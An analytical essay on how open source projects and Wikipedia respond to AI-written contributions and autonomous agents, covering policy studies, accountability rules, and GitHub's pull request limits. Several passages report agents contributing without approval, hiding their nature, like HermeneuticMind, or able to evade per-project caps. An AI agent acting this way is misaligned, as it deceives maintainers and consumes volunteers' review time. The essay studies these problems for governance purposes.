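The best count of AI policies comes from a September 2026 study by Hora and colleagues. They took the 2,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, a rough measure of popularity, that had at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026. They searched dedicated AI policies, contribution guidelines and agent instruction files for rules on AI. After removing false matches by hand, they had 245 repositories with a policy. They then added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and LLVM, for a total of 281.

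The three authors each classified a third of the policies. To check their consistency, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements, or 90%. The search may still have missed some bans, because it covered only agent instruction files containing the word "policy" and could have excluded a file that just told agents to stay away.

They found 188 countermeasures against AI slop:

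| Countermeasure | Count | Share of the 188 countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request | 91 | 48.4% |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restrict new or external users | 9 | 4.8% |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
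| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | 1.6% |

These percentages are shares of countermeasures, not of projects, and one policy can contain several countermeasures. The 26 bans on autonomous agents amount to about 9% of the 281 policies, if each ban comes from a different policy. The search found no AI policy in about 88% of the 2,000 repositories.

Explicit bans on agents are therefore uncommon, but many more projects would turn an agent away. Hora and colleagues found that 189 policies, or 67.3%, require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding the change, testing it or answering questions about it. An agent working without a person cannot meet that requirement. Another 42 policies, some of which may overlap with these, forbid AI-written code altogether. Their conclusion that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden" is reasonable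 if it includes these broader rules, but the 26 explicit bans alone would not support it.

Most of the study's 281 policies (83.3%) permit or encourage AI in code contributions. The 92 dedicated policy files tracked over time had 31 changes with a clearly stated reason. Eight of these tightened quality controls, and only three restricted the use of AI further, one of them by forbidding agents from interacting with the repository. By contrast, the maintainers of NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, dropped a prohibition on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for agents.

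### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

English Wikipedia's editors have focused on the text rather than on who or what submits it. Their earlier guideline, which Willison (2025) quoted, became official in November 2025 and covered only new articles written from scratch. According to Adair, many editors saw it as a placeholder.

On March 20, 2026, Wikipedia editors replaced an earlier rule with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The vote was 40 to 2, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The stated reason was that AI-generated text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if a human reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Translations from other language editions have separate guidance.

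Lebleu proposed the new rule, and editors adopted it two weeks after patrollers flagged TomWikiAssist, but pressure for such a rule had been building before then. Lebleu told 404 Media that more and more reports to administrators had concerned AI in recent months and that editors "were being overwhelmed". An earlier attempt at a stronger guideline had failed, although most participants agreed that Wikipedia needed something like it.

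The rule covers a person who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT as well as an agent that writes one. It does not stop an agent from correcting commas or arguing on a talk page. Wikipedia separately requires approval for bots, and TomWikiAssist said it was blocked because it didn't have that approval.

Even after a community bans AI-generated text, someone has to deal with the text that is already there. On Wikipedia, an editor who wants to remove a doubtful passage normally has to check it against its sources, which can take much longer than generating it did. By June 2026, Wikipedia had a second guideline to address this, on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. It lets editors undo a series of someone's edits without reviewing each one, once they have established that the person has a history of AI use.

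The guideline sets several conditions for removing a person's edits. The person must be blocked or largely inactive, meaning they have made no more than five article edits in the past 30 days. If they are blocked, they must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal can be in progress. The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, others that were very likely AI-generated. Whoever removes them must link to a discussion that justifies the removal.

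Editors can also nominate an article for deletion if the blocked or inactive person is its only significant contributor. If nobody objects within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions are met and deletes it. Any editor can keep the text, but must first review the content and its sources closely and take responsibility for them. This applies the argument about scarce review time by making whoever wants to keep the text do the checking.

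### Objections to a ban

A ban most affects agents that admit what they are. MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist both did so, whereas HermeneuticMind disguised its connections. The Wikipedian called TomWikiAssist's honesty a "silver lining" and asked what would happen when an agent didn't disclose. The Slop's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Articles* reported that one opponent of the March rule thought it would encourage people to lie about using AI. The Slop is an AI-run news site, so its account of the debate deserves some caution, but the rule does give people a reason to lie.

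Projects can reduce the incentive to hide an agent's involvement by punishing concealment and giving honest agents an alternative. The maintainers of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, say they don't penalise AI use but reject pull requests if they suspect that someone has hidden it. DSPy's rules tell agents to have their users submit the contribution themselves. Neither approach removes the problem, because an agent can still get a contribution accepted at a project that bans agents if it conceals what it is and its work looks human.

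Bans may also keep out sound work. TomWikiAssist's operator, Bryan Jacobs, called the ban on his agent an "overreaction", according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*. He had deployed it because he thought Wikipedia was missing important material and the agent could do a decent job of adding it. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, which summarizes an interview he gave to Nieman Lab, reports that he thought the community had its head in the sand.

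Jacobs had a point about quality, since at least one of the agent's articles was competent. But editors had to check the article to find that out, and he had not asked whether they wanted to. Gizmodo replied that Wikipedia's editors should decide what the site is missing. Even the agent described the block as fair. The block did not prevent Jacobs from contributing what he knew, since he could have read the sources and written the missing articles himself.

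A stronger objection is that banning agents could hurt human contributors. In the NuttX debate, Jehudi argued that matplotlib's wording was too strict for people who write their own code and use AI to help explain it to reviewers, especially if English isn't their first language. Jehudi saw having an agent submit the pull request as a natural next step, and proposed wording that would let maintainers punish low-value submissions without banning automation itself. Matplotlib's present rule addresses the language problem by allowing AI translation and proofreading, but it still requires the person to submit the work, which seems a small burden for someone who wrote the code.

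Hora and colleagues warn that countermeasures may make it harder for legitimate contributors to take part, and say it is unclear whether blocking users or restricting newcomers is sustainable for a project. Their study counted rules but didn't measure how much good or bad work those rules kept out, so both sides rely mostly on individual cases and maintainers' experience.

Finally, a ban depends on someone recognising the agent. Maintainers can partly avoid this problem by judging behaviour instead. Requests, a popular Python library, permanently bans accounts that act like bots, for example by sending pull requests in bulk, "whether they belong to a human or not". Vitest's three-day wait gives a wrongly suspected person time to respond, but an agent that checks its messages every half hour could respond too.

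Judging accounts by their behaviour works well enough for keeping out spam. It does little to detect an agent that submits careful work at a human pace, particularly one using the account of a person the community already trusts. Maintainers who worry mainly about review time may not mind missing such an agent. But for those who want to keep beginner tasks and conversations for people, the ban was meant to exclude exactly this kind of agent.

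## The case for accepting AI work when a named person answers for it

Some maintainers care more about finding a person who will answer for the work than about recognising agents. They think a project can accept AI-written code if an identifiable person has read it, can explain it and will deal with the consequences, such as a bug that appears after the merge. They care much less about how many of the lines a model wrote.

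The OpenInfra foundation's board welcomes AI use in the open source cloud computing projects covered by its *ai policy*, as long as every contribution has an accountable human author who fully understands it. It refuses purely autonomous submissions because nobody would maintain the work or follow up on problems. But it accepts submissions from well-documented automated processes, such as release tools, if a person or team takes responsibility for them.

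LLVM's maintainers arrived at a similar rule because they were short of review time. They reported in LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that accompanied the new policy, that AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" had increased over 2025. Before language models, they often reviewed any change that came in, because posting one suggested that the sender might become a long-term contributor. The policy now describes unreviewed model output as "extractive". LLVM's ban on agents that act without human approval follows from this rule, so in practice the view overlaps with the case for keeping agents out.

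### Disclosing, understanding and answering

Policies often require contributors to disclose AI use, understand the work and answer for it themselves. A contributor can meet some of these duties and break others. Suppose Mara labels her two-line calendar fix as AI-generated but never reads it. Or she might read and test the fix but not mention the chatbot. If she discloses the AI use and understands the fix but lets an agent reply to the maintainer's questions, she still isn't answering for the work herself.

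Disclosure helps a reviewer decide how closely to look. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes the maintainers of Spec Kit, a toolkit for AI-assisted programming, as saying that hidden AI use makes it harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". Contributors also need to understand the code they submit, because otherwise the reviewer is the first person to read it. Developers of Metasploit, a security testing tool, complained of neat, well-formatted work that "did nothing it said it did". And if contributors don't answer for themselves, the reviewer ends up supervising a model, which the maintainers of typescript-eslint, a tool that checks code for errors, call "babysitting someone's Claude instance".

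Some policies treat responsibility and disclosure as separate duties. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) requires contributors to Fedora Linux to take responsibility for their work and, separately, to disclose when a significant part of it comes from an AI tool. LLVM's policy began as a draft based on Fedora's. According to It's FOSS, a Linux news site, the later version replaced vague wording about "owning the contribution" with explicit duties to review the work and be prepared to answer questions.

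Under the final rule, LLVM contributors must read and review all model-written code or text before asking anyone else to, and should be able to answer questions about it during review. Manita and Amari take this to mean answering without going back to the AI. They consider it more demanding than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which doesn't require the person overseeing a system to demonstrate any understanding of its output. But LLVM's wording doesn't prohibit consulting a model. It only discourages contributors from passing a maintainer's feedback to one, because this "doesn't help anyone grow". A contributor who asks a chatbot about a difficult point, checks the explanation and then replies would arguably comply.

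Enforcement is fairly simple and doesn't require proof that a model wrote the code. A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy pastes in a standard reply asking why it is valuable enough to review. The contributor can then make the change smaller, simpler or more useful. Maintainers can also label it "extractive" to warn other reviewers, and can ask moderators to lock the conversation if the contributor doesn't improve the work.

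### Labels and ready-made policies

The most common form of disclosure is a short label in the commit message. In June 2023 the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open source projects, recommended but did not require that contributors write "Generated-by:" and identify the tool. Apache hoped that release software could later collect these labels into a machine-readable record.

OpenInfra's board began drafting its own policy that November (Collier, 2024, *OpenInfra Board of Directors Approves Policy for AI Generated Content*). The policy borrowed Apache's label, and in 2025 OpenInfra made labelling mandatory and added "Assisted-By" for work in which AI played a supporting role. A September 2026 revision recommends "Assisted-By" for future contributions but still accepts Apache's label. Contributors must also explain how much of the change came from the tool and give any prompts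 or background that reviewers need. A separate "Signed-Off-By" line identifies the person who takes responsibility for the whole commit.

OpenInfra tells reviewers that an AI label is not grounds for rejection, which gives contributors less reason to hide AI use.

Organisations want AI labels for different reasons. OpenInfra uses them so that people can trace where code came from if questions arise later, for example about copyright. LLVM's maintainers say their labels are meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM a model generated. The formats also differ, and RedMonk, an analyst firm, describes them as fragmenting into incompatible conventions. Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, forbids AI labels in commits and wants disclosure in the pull request description instead. A study that counts only commit labels will therefore miss some disclosures.

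Projects can copy these rules from one of three policies offered by Scientific Python, a community that publishes shared guidance for research software. The most permissive policy accepts AI-assisted work like any other if contributors name the tool, understand every line and respond to reviewers themselves. The middle policy also requires a link to a discussion in which a maintainer agreed to the change beforehand. Maintainers under the strictest policy refuse unsolicited AI-generated pull requests but consider disclosed, fully reviewed fixes case by case.

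All three versions exclude autonomous agents but allow AI for translation and grammar. They also forbid an AI from signing off on a commit, since the sign-off is a legal promise that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The surrounding guidance is a little looser about conversation. Under it, people should respond personally, but if an AI responds for them, they should say so.

### Six organisations compared

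Manita and Amari scored six organisations' policies on six dimensions. Disclosure covers whether contributors must declare AI use, responsibility covers who is accountable, and human oversight covers what a person must review and be able to explain. Licensing covers copyright and the terms of AI tools, and enforcement covers how maintainers check compliance and what happens to people who break the rules. The last dimension is whether the policy protects maintainers from too much review work.

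A policy scores 0 on a dimension it doesn't address, 1 if it mentions the dimension, and 2 if it makes a recommendation. It scores 3 if it sets a requirement that doesn't distinguish autonomous agents from people using AI, 4 if the requirement also covers autonomous agents, and 5 if the requirement can also be verified or enforced.

| Dimension | LLVM | matplotlib | OpenInfra | SymPy | Apache | Linux Foundation |
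|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human oversight | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Enforcement | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Maintainer workload | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 30) | 20 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 7 |

The individual scores are more informative than the totals. Matplotlib and OpenInfra both have 18, but matplotlib's policy is strongest on enforcement and has almost nothing specific to AI on licensing, while OpenInfra's is strong on disclosure and licensing and weak on enforcement. No policy scored above 2 on maintainer workload, because none of the six included a practical limit such as a cap on submissions.

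A policy with a low total isn't necessarily bad. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* deliberately treats AI-generated code like any other code and adds advice on licensing. It leaves most other matters to individual projects, which lowers its total.

The scores also measure what a policy covers, not whether it works. Manita and Amari say that a higher score would not necessarily have prevented an incident, and that independent coders should repeat the scoring before anyone treats it as stable. At least one score is odd: Apache gets 4 for licensing, which should require a rule that covers autonomous agents, but its policy doesn't explicitly address them. The comparison also stops on May 7, 2026. OpenInfra's revised policy now refuses autonomous submissions that have no accountable human, so its 3 for responsibility is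 probably too low.

### When there is no person to hold responsible

The community around SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, found a gap in this kind of rule during the week of the matplotlib dispute. Its maintainers had merged an AI policy weeks earlier, after months of discussion about low-quality pull requests. The policy required contributors to understand their code and be able to defend it. MJ Rathbun then opened a pull request. Manita and Amari quote the SymPy community's description of the problem: "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing".

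People recognised the agent's account and SymPy rejected its pull request, so the gap did not get the agent's code into the project. The difficulty comes afterwards, when maintainers want somebody to repair the damage and the person responsible under the policy is a contributor who may not exist.

Manita proposed an amendment to restrict autonomous agents and add a human-verification checkbox to SymPy's pull request form. The proposal closed unmerged in March, and the related issue was still open in May, so he has some stake in describing this as a gap. But RedMonk reached a similar conclusion about open source policies generally, finding that most assume a human is operating the tool and only a handful deal with fully autonomous agents.

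When a policy names the case, as OpenInfra's now does, maintainers know what to do with the contribution, but they still don't know who ran the agent.

### What accountability costs

Yang and colleagues studied the AI rules of 67 open source projects, using texts available in February 2026. They began with the 800 most-starred GitHub repositories, found 37 code projects with explicit rules, and followed links from those to another 30. This method is good for finding the range of rules but not for estimating how common they are.

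Forty of the projects were classed as mainly concerned with boundaries and accountability, the approach taken by LLVM and OpenInfra. Another 14 mainly prohibited AI contributions, and 13 relied on their ordinary quality standards regardless of the tool used. The categories overlap, since 43% of the accountability group also excluded some AI contributions, such as fully generated pull requests.

The study sorts the projects' measures into four groups containing 12 strategies, and discusses the costs of nearly all of them:

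| Group | Strategy | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what may enter | Exclude some AI work | Fewer ways to take part |
| | Require disclosure | Extra reporting; fear of different treatment |
| | Require licence checks | Contributors must judge legal questions |
| Restoring responsibility and evidence | Hold a person accountable | A higher bar for taking part |
| | Require tests or other evidence | More preparation before submitting |
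| | Write rules for AI tools | Tools may ignore them; maintainers must keep them current |
| Protecting review time | Require small, agreed changes | More work in earlier discussion; less room for casual contributions |
| | Limit open submissions | Longer waits, especially for newcomers |
| | Close, block or ban | Depends on other rules being in place |
| | Tighten security reporting | Weak but useful leads may be lost |
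| Changing the surroundings | Close or move a channel | Contributors must adapt; projects take on new infrastructure |
| | Remove rewards | Some good-faith reporters may leave |

Most of these burdens fall on contributors, largely by design, but a careful newcomer has to do the same paperwork as someone who submits AI output without reading it. Yang and colleagues advise projects to add controls gradually, and warn against special AI rules where existing quality checks would be enough.

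Their study, like Manita and Amari's, analysed what projects wrote, not whether maintainers enforced the rules or whether review became easier. Yang and colleagues note that little is known about how often people comply with disclosure requirements.

### Checking before contact in the MDASH pilot

Codename MDASH, a pilot by GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, gives some idea of what happens when people check AI output before a maintainer sees it. The pilot looked for security flaws in six open source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) reported in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that it turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports.

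商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the steps. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a fix before contacting the maintainers. This took about two days per project on average. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the reported flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached official releases.

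One of the projects was ImageMagick, which processes images. A maintainer there said that just reading and understanding a security report had usually taken 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient. At an hour each, 1,000 unfiltered reports would take maintainers 1,000 hours.

The results are encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. The researchers were professionals, and all six projects came from a GitHub funding programme for open source security. No comparison group received unchecked reports. Part of the drop from thousands of findings to 99 came from removing duplicates, so it doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

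Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which scans open source software for vulnerabilities, provides a contrast. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings, of which 217 were marked fixed. VulnCheck, a security company, argued that the scanner shifts the work of validation to maintainers. It noted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The two programmes' fix rates are not directly comparable, because more than 80% of Anthropic's findings were not public and the programmes differ enormously in scale. But the curl figure suggests why an extra human check is useful.

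Better models have not removed the need for a named person to answer for AI work either. Curl's lead developer ended its bug bounty in February 2026 because of made-up AI reports. By October, his *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) described a flood of mostly good reports that still took hours to days each to assess. They rarely contained fixes, and many described real bugs that were not security problems. He also wrote that better reports take more time, presumably because a maintainer can't dismiss them at a glance.

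Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, raises a reasonable objection to having outsiders do the checking. He argues that maintainers can now run the same models themselves, and that an outside reporter they don't already trust can't do much to help them decide which findings are real, because they have to check the reporter's work anyway. Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, is probably right about strangers. But MDASH's researchers had the backing of two organisations that the maintainers already knew, and they supplied fixes as well as findings. A name on a report helps much less if nobody has reason to trust it.

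### Ticking the box without reading the code

The obvious weakness of an accountability rule is that contributors can claim to have followed it when they haven't. openEuler, an open source operating system project, requires contributors using AI to confirm that they have reviewed the code manually and fully understand its technical implications and the work of maintaining it. Someone who hasn't read the code can still confirm this, as can an agent, and the reviewer can't tell the difference from the confirmation or the code.

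A declaration is still useful because honest contributors learn from it what the project expects, and maintainers have a clear reason to act against someone who turns out to have lied. Asking questions is a better test, since a person who doesn't understand a change may struggle to explain why it takes one approach rather than another. But they can paste the reviewer's question into a chatbot and send back a good answer, and the conversation uses up the review time that the rule was meant to save.

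Even a sincere, knowledgeable contributor may not save the reviewer much work. Yang and colleagues describe a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers. A member of the project's technical steering committee had generated it with Claude Code. Responsibility was clear, but the submission still led more than 80 developers to petition for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. Reviewing 19,000 lines takes a long time even when a named person answers for them, which is one reason many accountability policies also require small changes or prior agreement.

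Another response is to ask for evidence that a reviewer can inspect. The maintainers of Kornia, a computer vision library, require contributors to paste in test logs for any functional change and cite an existing library that others can check the implementation against. Agent Trace, a proposed format, would record which lines came from AI and link them to the conversation that produced them. Disclosure would then depend less on contributors' memory or honesty, but even a complete record wouldn't show that anybody understood the code.

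Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, propose a more ambitious system, the Agent Governance Manifest. A project would keep a file, readable by both people and agents, that defines which parts of the code are risky and what evidence each kind of change needs. The contributor's agent would assemble the evidence and a person would confirm it. The maintainer would see what was missing and whether the contribution was ready for review, and would still make the final decision. Gao and colleagues audited 50 GitHub repositories and found none with a comparable project-wide arrangement.

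In a test of the idea, 15 people acted as reviewers. With the manifest's materials, they identified a contribution's exact risk label in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without them. They rated the support they received at 6.14 out of 7 with the materials and 3.27 without. In a separate test, 15 contributors used agents to prepare 45 evidence packages. All 45 represented the main facts about risk and readiness correctly, and 41 passed a strict check of their structure.

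This is decent evidence that a standard format makes information easier to find. It is much weaker evidence about accountability, because an agent prepares the package and a person only has to confirm it, which they can still do without reading it. The approach would probably help most with evidence that a maintainer's own software can rerun, such as a test.

An even better example in LLVM's policy is a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's behaviour. A reviewer can rely on such a proof to judge whether the change is correct without trusting the contributor, though the project may still want a person to look after the code once it is merged.

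## The case for judging contributions on merit and limiting their volume

A machine-checked proof is equally good whoever submits it. Some maintainers would have reviewers judge every contribution only on the work itself, because they doubt that a project can tell whether a person, a person with a chatbot or an agent wrote it. Reviewers' time is limited, so these maintainers would also cap how much of it any one account can take up.

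Good evidence supports the doubt about authorship. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as AI slop. Only 13.9% disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. In 117 cases, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated. Nobody knows how many of those guesses were right, and Raskin and colleagues accept that the label may also cover weak work by human beginners.

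### Judging the work

Curl's maintainers have made this approach work for pull requests. According to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026), nobody at curl reviews a pull request until it has passed all 200 of the project's automated test jobs. An agent that submits broken code therefore uses up computing time rather than volunteers' time. Curl's lead developer says pull requests have not been a problem there.

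Tests catch only some of what maintainers reject, though. In the slop study, maintainers said that 42 pull requests failed to build and 76 duplicated another open request, and software can largely check for both problems. They also said that 122 made no sense, 92 had no point and 64 did not fix the underlying problem. Someone who knows the project usually has to make those judgements. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 pull requests.

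Having AI do part of the reviewing, as some would like, may not save maintainers any work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after GitHub's Copilot reviewer arrived, maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. Their overall workload went up, though a project with a backlog might welcome the extra reviews.

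In *Banning Agent PRs Won't Save Open Source*, Scarlett, who helps maintain the open source agent goose, suggests that reviewers begin with the prompt, the session transcript and the reasons for the main decisions instead of 500 lines of code. Scarlett also works for a company that builds a tool for recording this material. A reviewer could quickly see from the transcript if a contributor had asked for the wrong thing, but someone would still have to check that the code does what the transcript describes.

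Correct changes can also be unwelcome. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, described three pull requests that fixed spelling and grammar in code comments. The contributor had been almost inactive on GitHub since 2018 and had no known connection with the project. The fixes were right and harmless, but Neil closed all three because he suspected that the contributor wanted to pad a profile. Reviewers who judge on merit are supposed to ignore motive, but they could still reject these changes because, as Neil also thought, they improved nothing that mattered. Matplotlib's maintainers eventually judged MJ Rathbun's speed-up on its merits in the same way.

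The harder problem is that review is partly teaching. A maintainer interviewed for *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) used to enjoy reviewing flawed first attempts because the mistakes came from "a genuine effort to learn", but now felt like an unpaid tester of robots' code. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) makes the same complaint for the Godot game engine. Its reviewers put up with tedious work because they might be training a future maintainer, and they find it demoralising when their feedback goes to a machine. Two identical pull requests can therefore differ in value to a project, depending on whether the sender is likely to learn from the review and come back.

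### More pull requests, few reviewers

In January 2023, developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub. By 2026, the monthly total had passed 90 million, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, dates the higher figure to March.

The figures cover only merged pull requests, so they leave out everything that maintainers rejected. They presumably also include much work that company teams merged into their own projects. They show that people are producing far more code, but not how much more volunteers have to review.

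Raskin and colleagues summarise an analysis of 294 repositories in which the number of pull requests rose in 2025 while the share that maintainers merged fell. One-time contributors' merge rate also fell relative to other contributors'. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that by late June 2026 Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. Godot already had too few qualified reviewers before AI-generated contributions increased, and its foundation says it had "successfully ignored" the shortage until then.

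### The controls on GitHub

GitHub had temporary interaction limits long before agents began opening pull requests. GitHub's *Introducing temporary interaction limits* described a 24-hour restriction meant to let heated discussions cool down. In December 2020, GitHub extended the maximum to six months (*Powerful updates to temporary interaction limits*).

GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* describes the three settings. The mildest keeps out accounts that are less than 24 hours old and have never contributed to the project. The next keeps out everyone who hasn't already contributed to the project's main code, and the strictest lets in only people with write access (permission to change the code directly). People who are kept out can't comment, open issues or pull requests, or react with an emoji until the restriction expires.

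GitHub added lasting controls in February 2026, letting maintainers turn off pull requests entirely or limit them to collaborators. Under the collaborators-only setting, outsiders can still read pull requests and comment on them. Hora and colleagues found that PocketBase, a ready-made backend for apps, temporarily stopped outsiders from opening pull requests because of "recent LLM spam". MacManus describes two other projects, tldraw and Flue, that refuse outside pull requests and prefer to have their own agents write the changes. Refusing outside pull requests protects reviewers very well, but it gives up on judging by merit, since reviewers never read a stranger's good code.

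As a compromise, GitHub has since June 17 let maintainers cap the number of pull requests that a user without write access can have open in a repository at one time. A contributor who reaches the cap must close one, or wait for a maintainer to close or merge one, before opening another. Pull requests that an AI agent opens for a user count towards that user's total. Maintainers can exempt up to 100 trusted contributors by putting them on a bypass list, which gives them no other powers.

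Some projects set similar limits in writing. Kilo Code, a coding agent project, allows three pull requests per contributor. Someone has to notice when a contributor exceeds a written limit, whereas GitHub's software blocks the extra request automatically.

Draft pull requests don't count towards GitHub's cap. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* reported that a developer asked whether people could use drafts to get around the cap. GitHub's Camilla Moraes replied that maintainers can filter drafts out, and that GitHub would reconsider if enough people complained.

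On June 29, GitHub (2026) also began letting maintainers allow only people with write access to open issues. Chiang worries more about this control than about the cap, because people who don't write code mainly report problems through issues. In August, GitHub relaxed the rule slightly by letting helpers who sort issues but can't change code open them too (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026).

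Other changes made the controls easier to manage. Since July 16, administrators have been able to archive a pull request, which closes and locks it and hides it from everyone but themselves (GitHub, *Repository admins can archive pull requests*, 2026). In August, GitHub let organisations set the cap for all their repositories at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). On October 28, it added automatic exemptions from the cap for accounts that are above a chosen age or already have a chosen number of pull requests merged in that repository.

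GitHub was also developing a cap on how many issues each user may have open and exploring limits that would apply across unrelated repositories. It does not appear to have released either.

### What a cap of two allows

Suppose 300 projects each limit a contributor to two open pull requests. An agent that opens two in every project has 600 open at once without exceeding any limit. If each takes a maintainer 20 minutes to review, the agent has created 200 hours of work for volunteers. The maintainers of each project see only two requests, which might have come from a keen newcomer.

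GitHub acknowledges this weakness. It has the data to count one account's requests across the whole site, which no single project's maintainers can do easily. An operator could set an overall limit in the agent's own software, but maintainers would have to trust that the operator had done so. The cap also applies to each account separately, so an operator with three accounts gets three allowances in every project.

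A cap on open requests also does not limit how many an account can submit in a day, because closing one frees a place. If an OpenClaw agent closed one pull request and opened another at each of its half-hourly turns, it could submit 48 a day to one project without ever having more than two open. Maintainers also free places when they close requests. In the slop study, half of the unmerged pull requests closed within about six and a half hours. At that speed, an account with two places could submit seven or eight a day, and it could submit even more if a maintainer rejected bad work faster. An hourly or daily limit would prevent this, but GitHub's cap does not include one.

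### Vouching and track records

Ghostty's maintainers limit who may submit work. Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, wrote Vouch, a tool that keeps a list of the project's trusted contributors. To join, a newcomer starts a discussion and explains in their own words what they want to change and why. If a maintainer approves, the newcomer goes on the list and can open pull requests. Software closes pull requests from anyone not on the list. Other projects can adopt Vouch and draw on one another's lists.

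Having to write a short introduction is a small burden for a newcomer who wants to work on Ghostty for months, but it may well put off someone who has spotted one mistake and has ten minutes to fix it. There seem to be no figures on how many people give up for this reason. Vouching also means that maintainers spend some of their time reading introductions instead of code. A language model can write an introduction, but a paragraph takes much less time to read than a pull request.

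Under Godot's gentler rule, contributors with three or fewer merged pull requests need explicit permission before they submit new features or major restructuring. They can start with bug fixes and documentation, and maintainers get to know them before reviewing anything large.

Under all of these arrangements, maintainers again judge a contribution partly by who sent it. In the slop study, maintainers cited the author's profile as a reason for 82 pull requests, for example because a new account had opened several in a short time. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, says this puts newcomers at a disadvantage. When GitHub introduced its February controls, one developer called them "anti-OSS" and predicted that they would keep new members out. Others replied that maintainers have always been free to refuse outside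 contributions. A cap restricts beginners less than the February controls do, since someone with a single fix to offer can still submit it.

It is less clear that account age and past merges identify people who deserve more trust. An agent's account ages as fast as a human's, and an agent can build up a record of merges by submitting trivial corrections. An agent working through its user's ten-year-old account would pass an age test immediately. Chiang points out that the malicious releases in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from developer accounts that people already trusted. In Chiang's view, limits on outsiders reduce the volume of submissions but do not solve the problem of trust.

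### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

Curl reduced its volume problem by ending the rewards that its bug bounty had paid since April 2019 for reports of genuine security flaws. According to Chiang, the bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. More than 15% of submissions used to be valid, but the share fell below 5% from 2025. Maintainers had examined about seven reports for each real flaw at the older rate, and they examined at least 20 at the newer one.

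On January 26, 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that its bug bounty programme would end on January 31. He blamed an explosion of AI slop, though he also thought that reports which weren't obviously slop had got worse. The bounty gave people a reason to send in plausible but made-up reports, since writing one took almost no effort and it might pay if they got lucky.

Curl still accepts vulnerability reports but no longer pays for them. When the bounty ended, the project directed reporters to GitHub's private reporting feature or curl's security email address. The change removed the financial motive for making up flaws, but it didn't lead to a lasting reduction in work because of the flood of better reports that Stenberg described in October. AI models also got much better at finding bugs over the same months, so the improvement in reports can't be credited to the end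 of the bounty.

### Whether the limits have helped

The public evidence for GitHub's cap is mainly three statements that GitHub published in its own post about the feature. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT said the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux machines, said it lets the project keep outside contributions at a level its maintainers can handle. Vincent Koc of OpenClaw welcomed a ready-made tool, since OpenClaw had previously built its own bots to fight spam.

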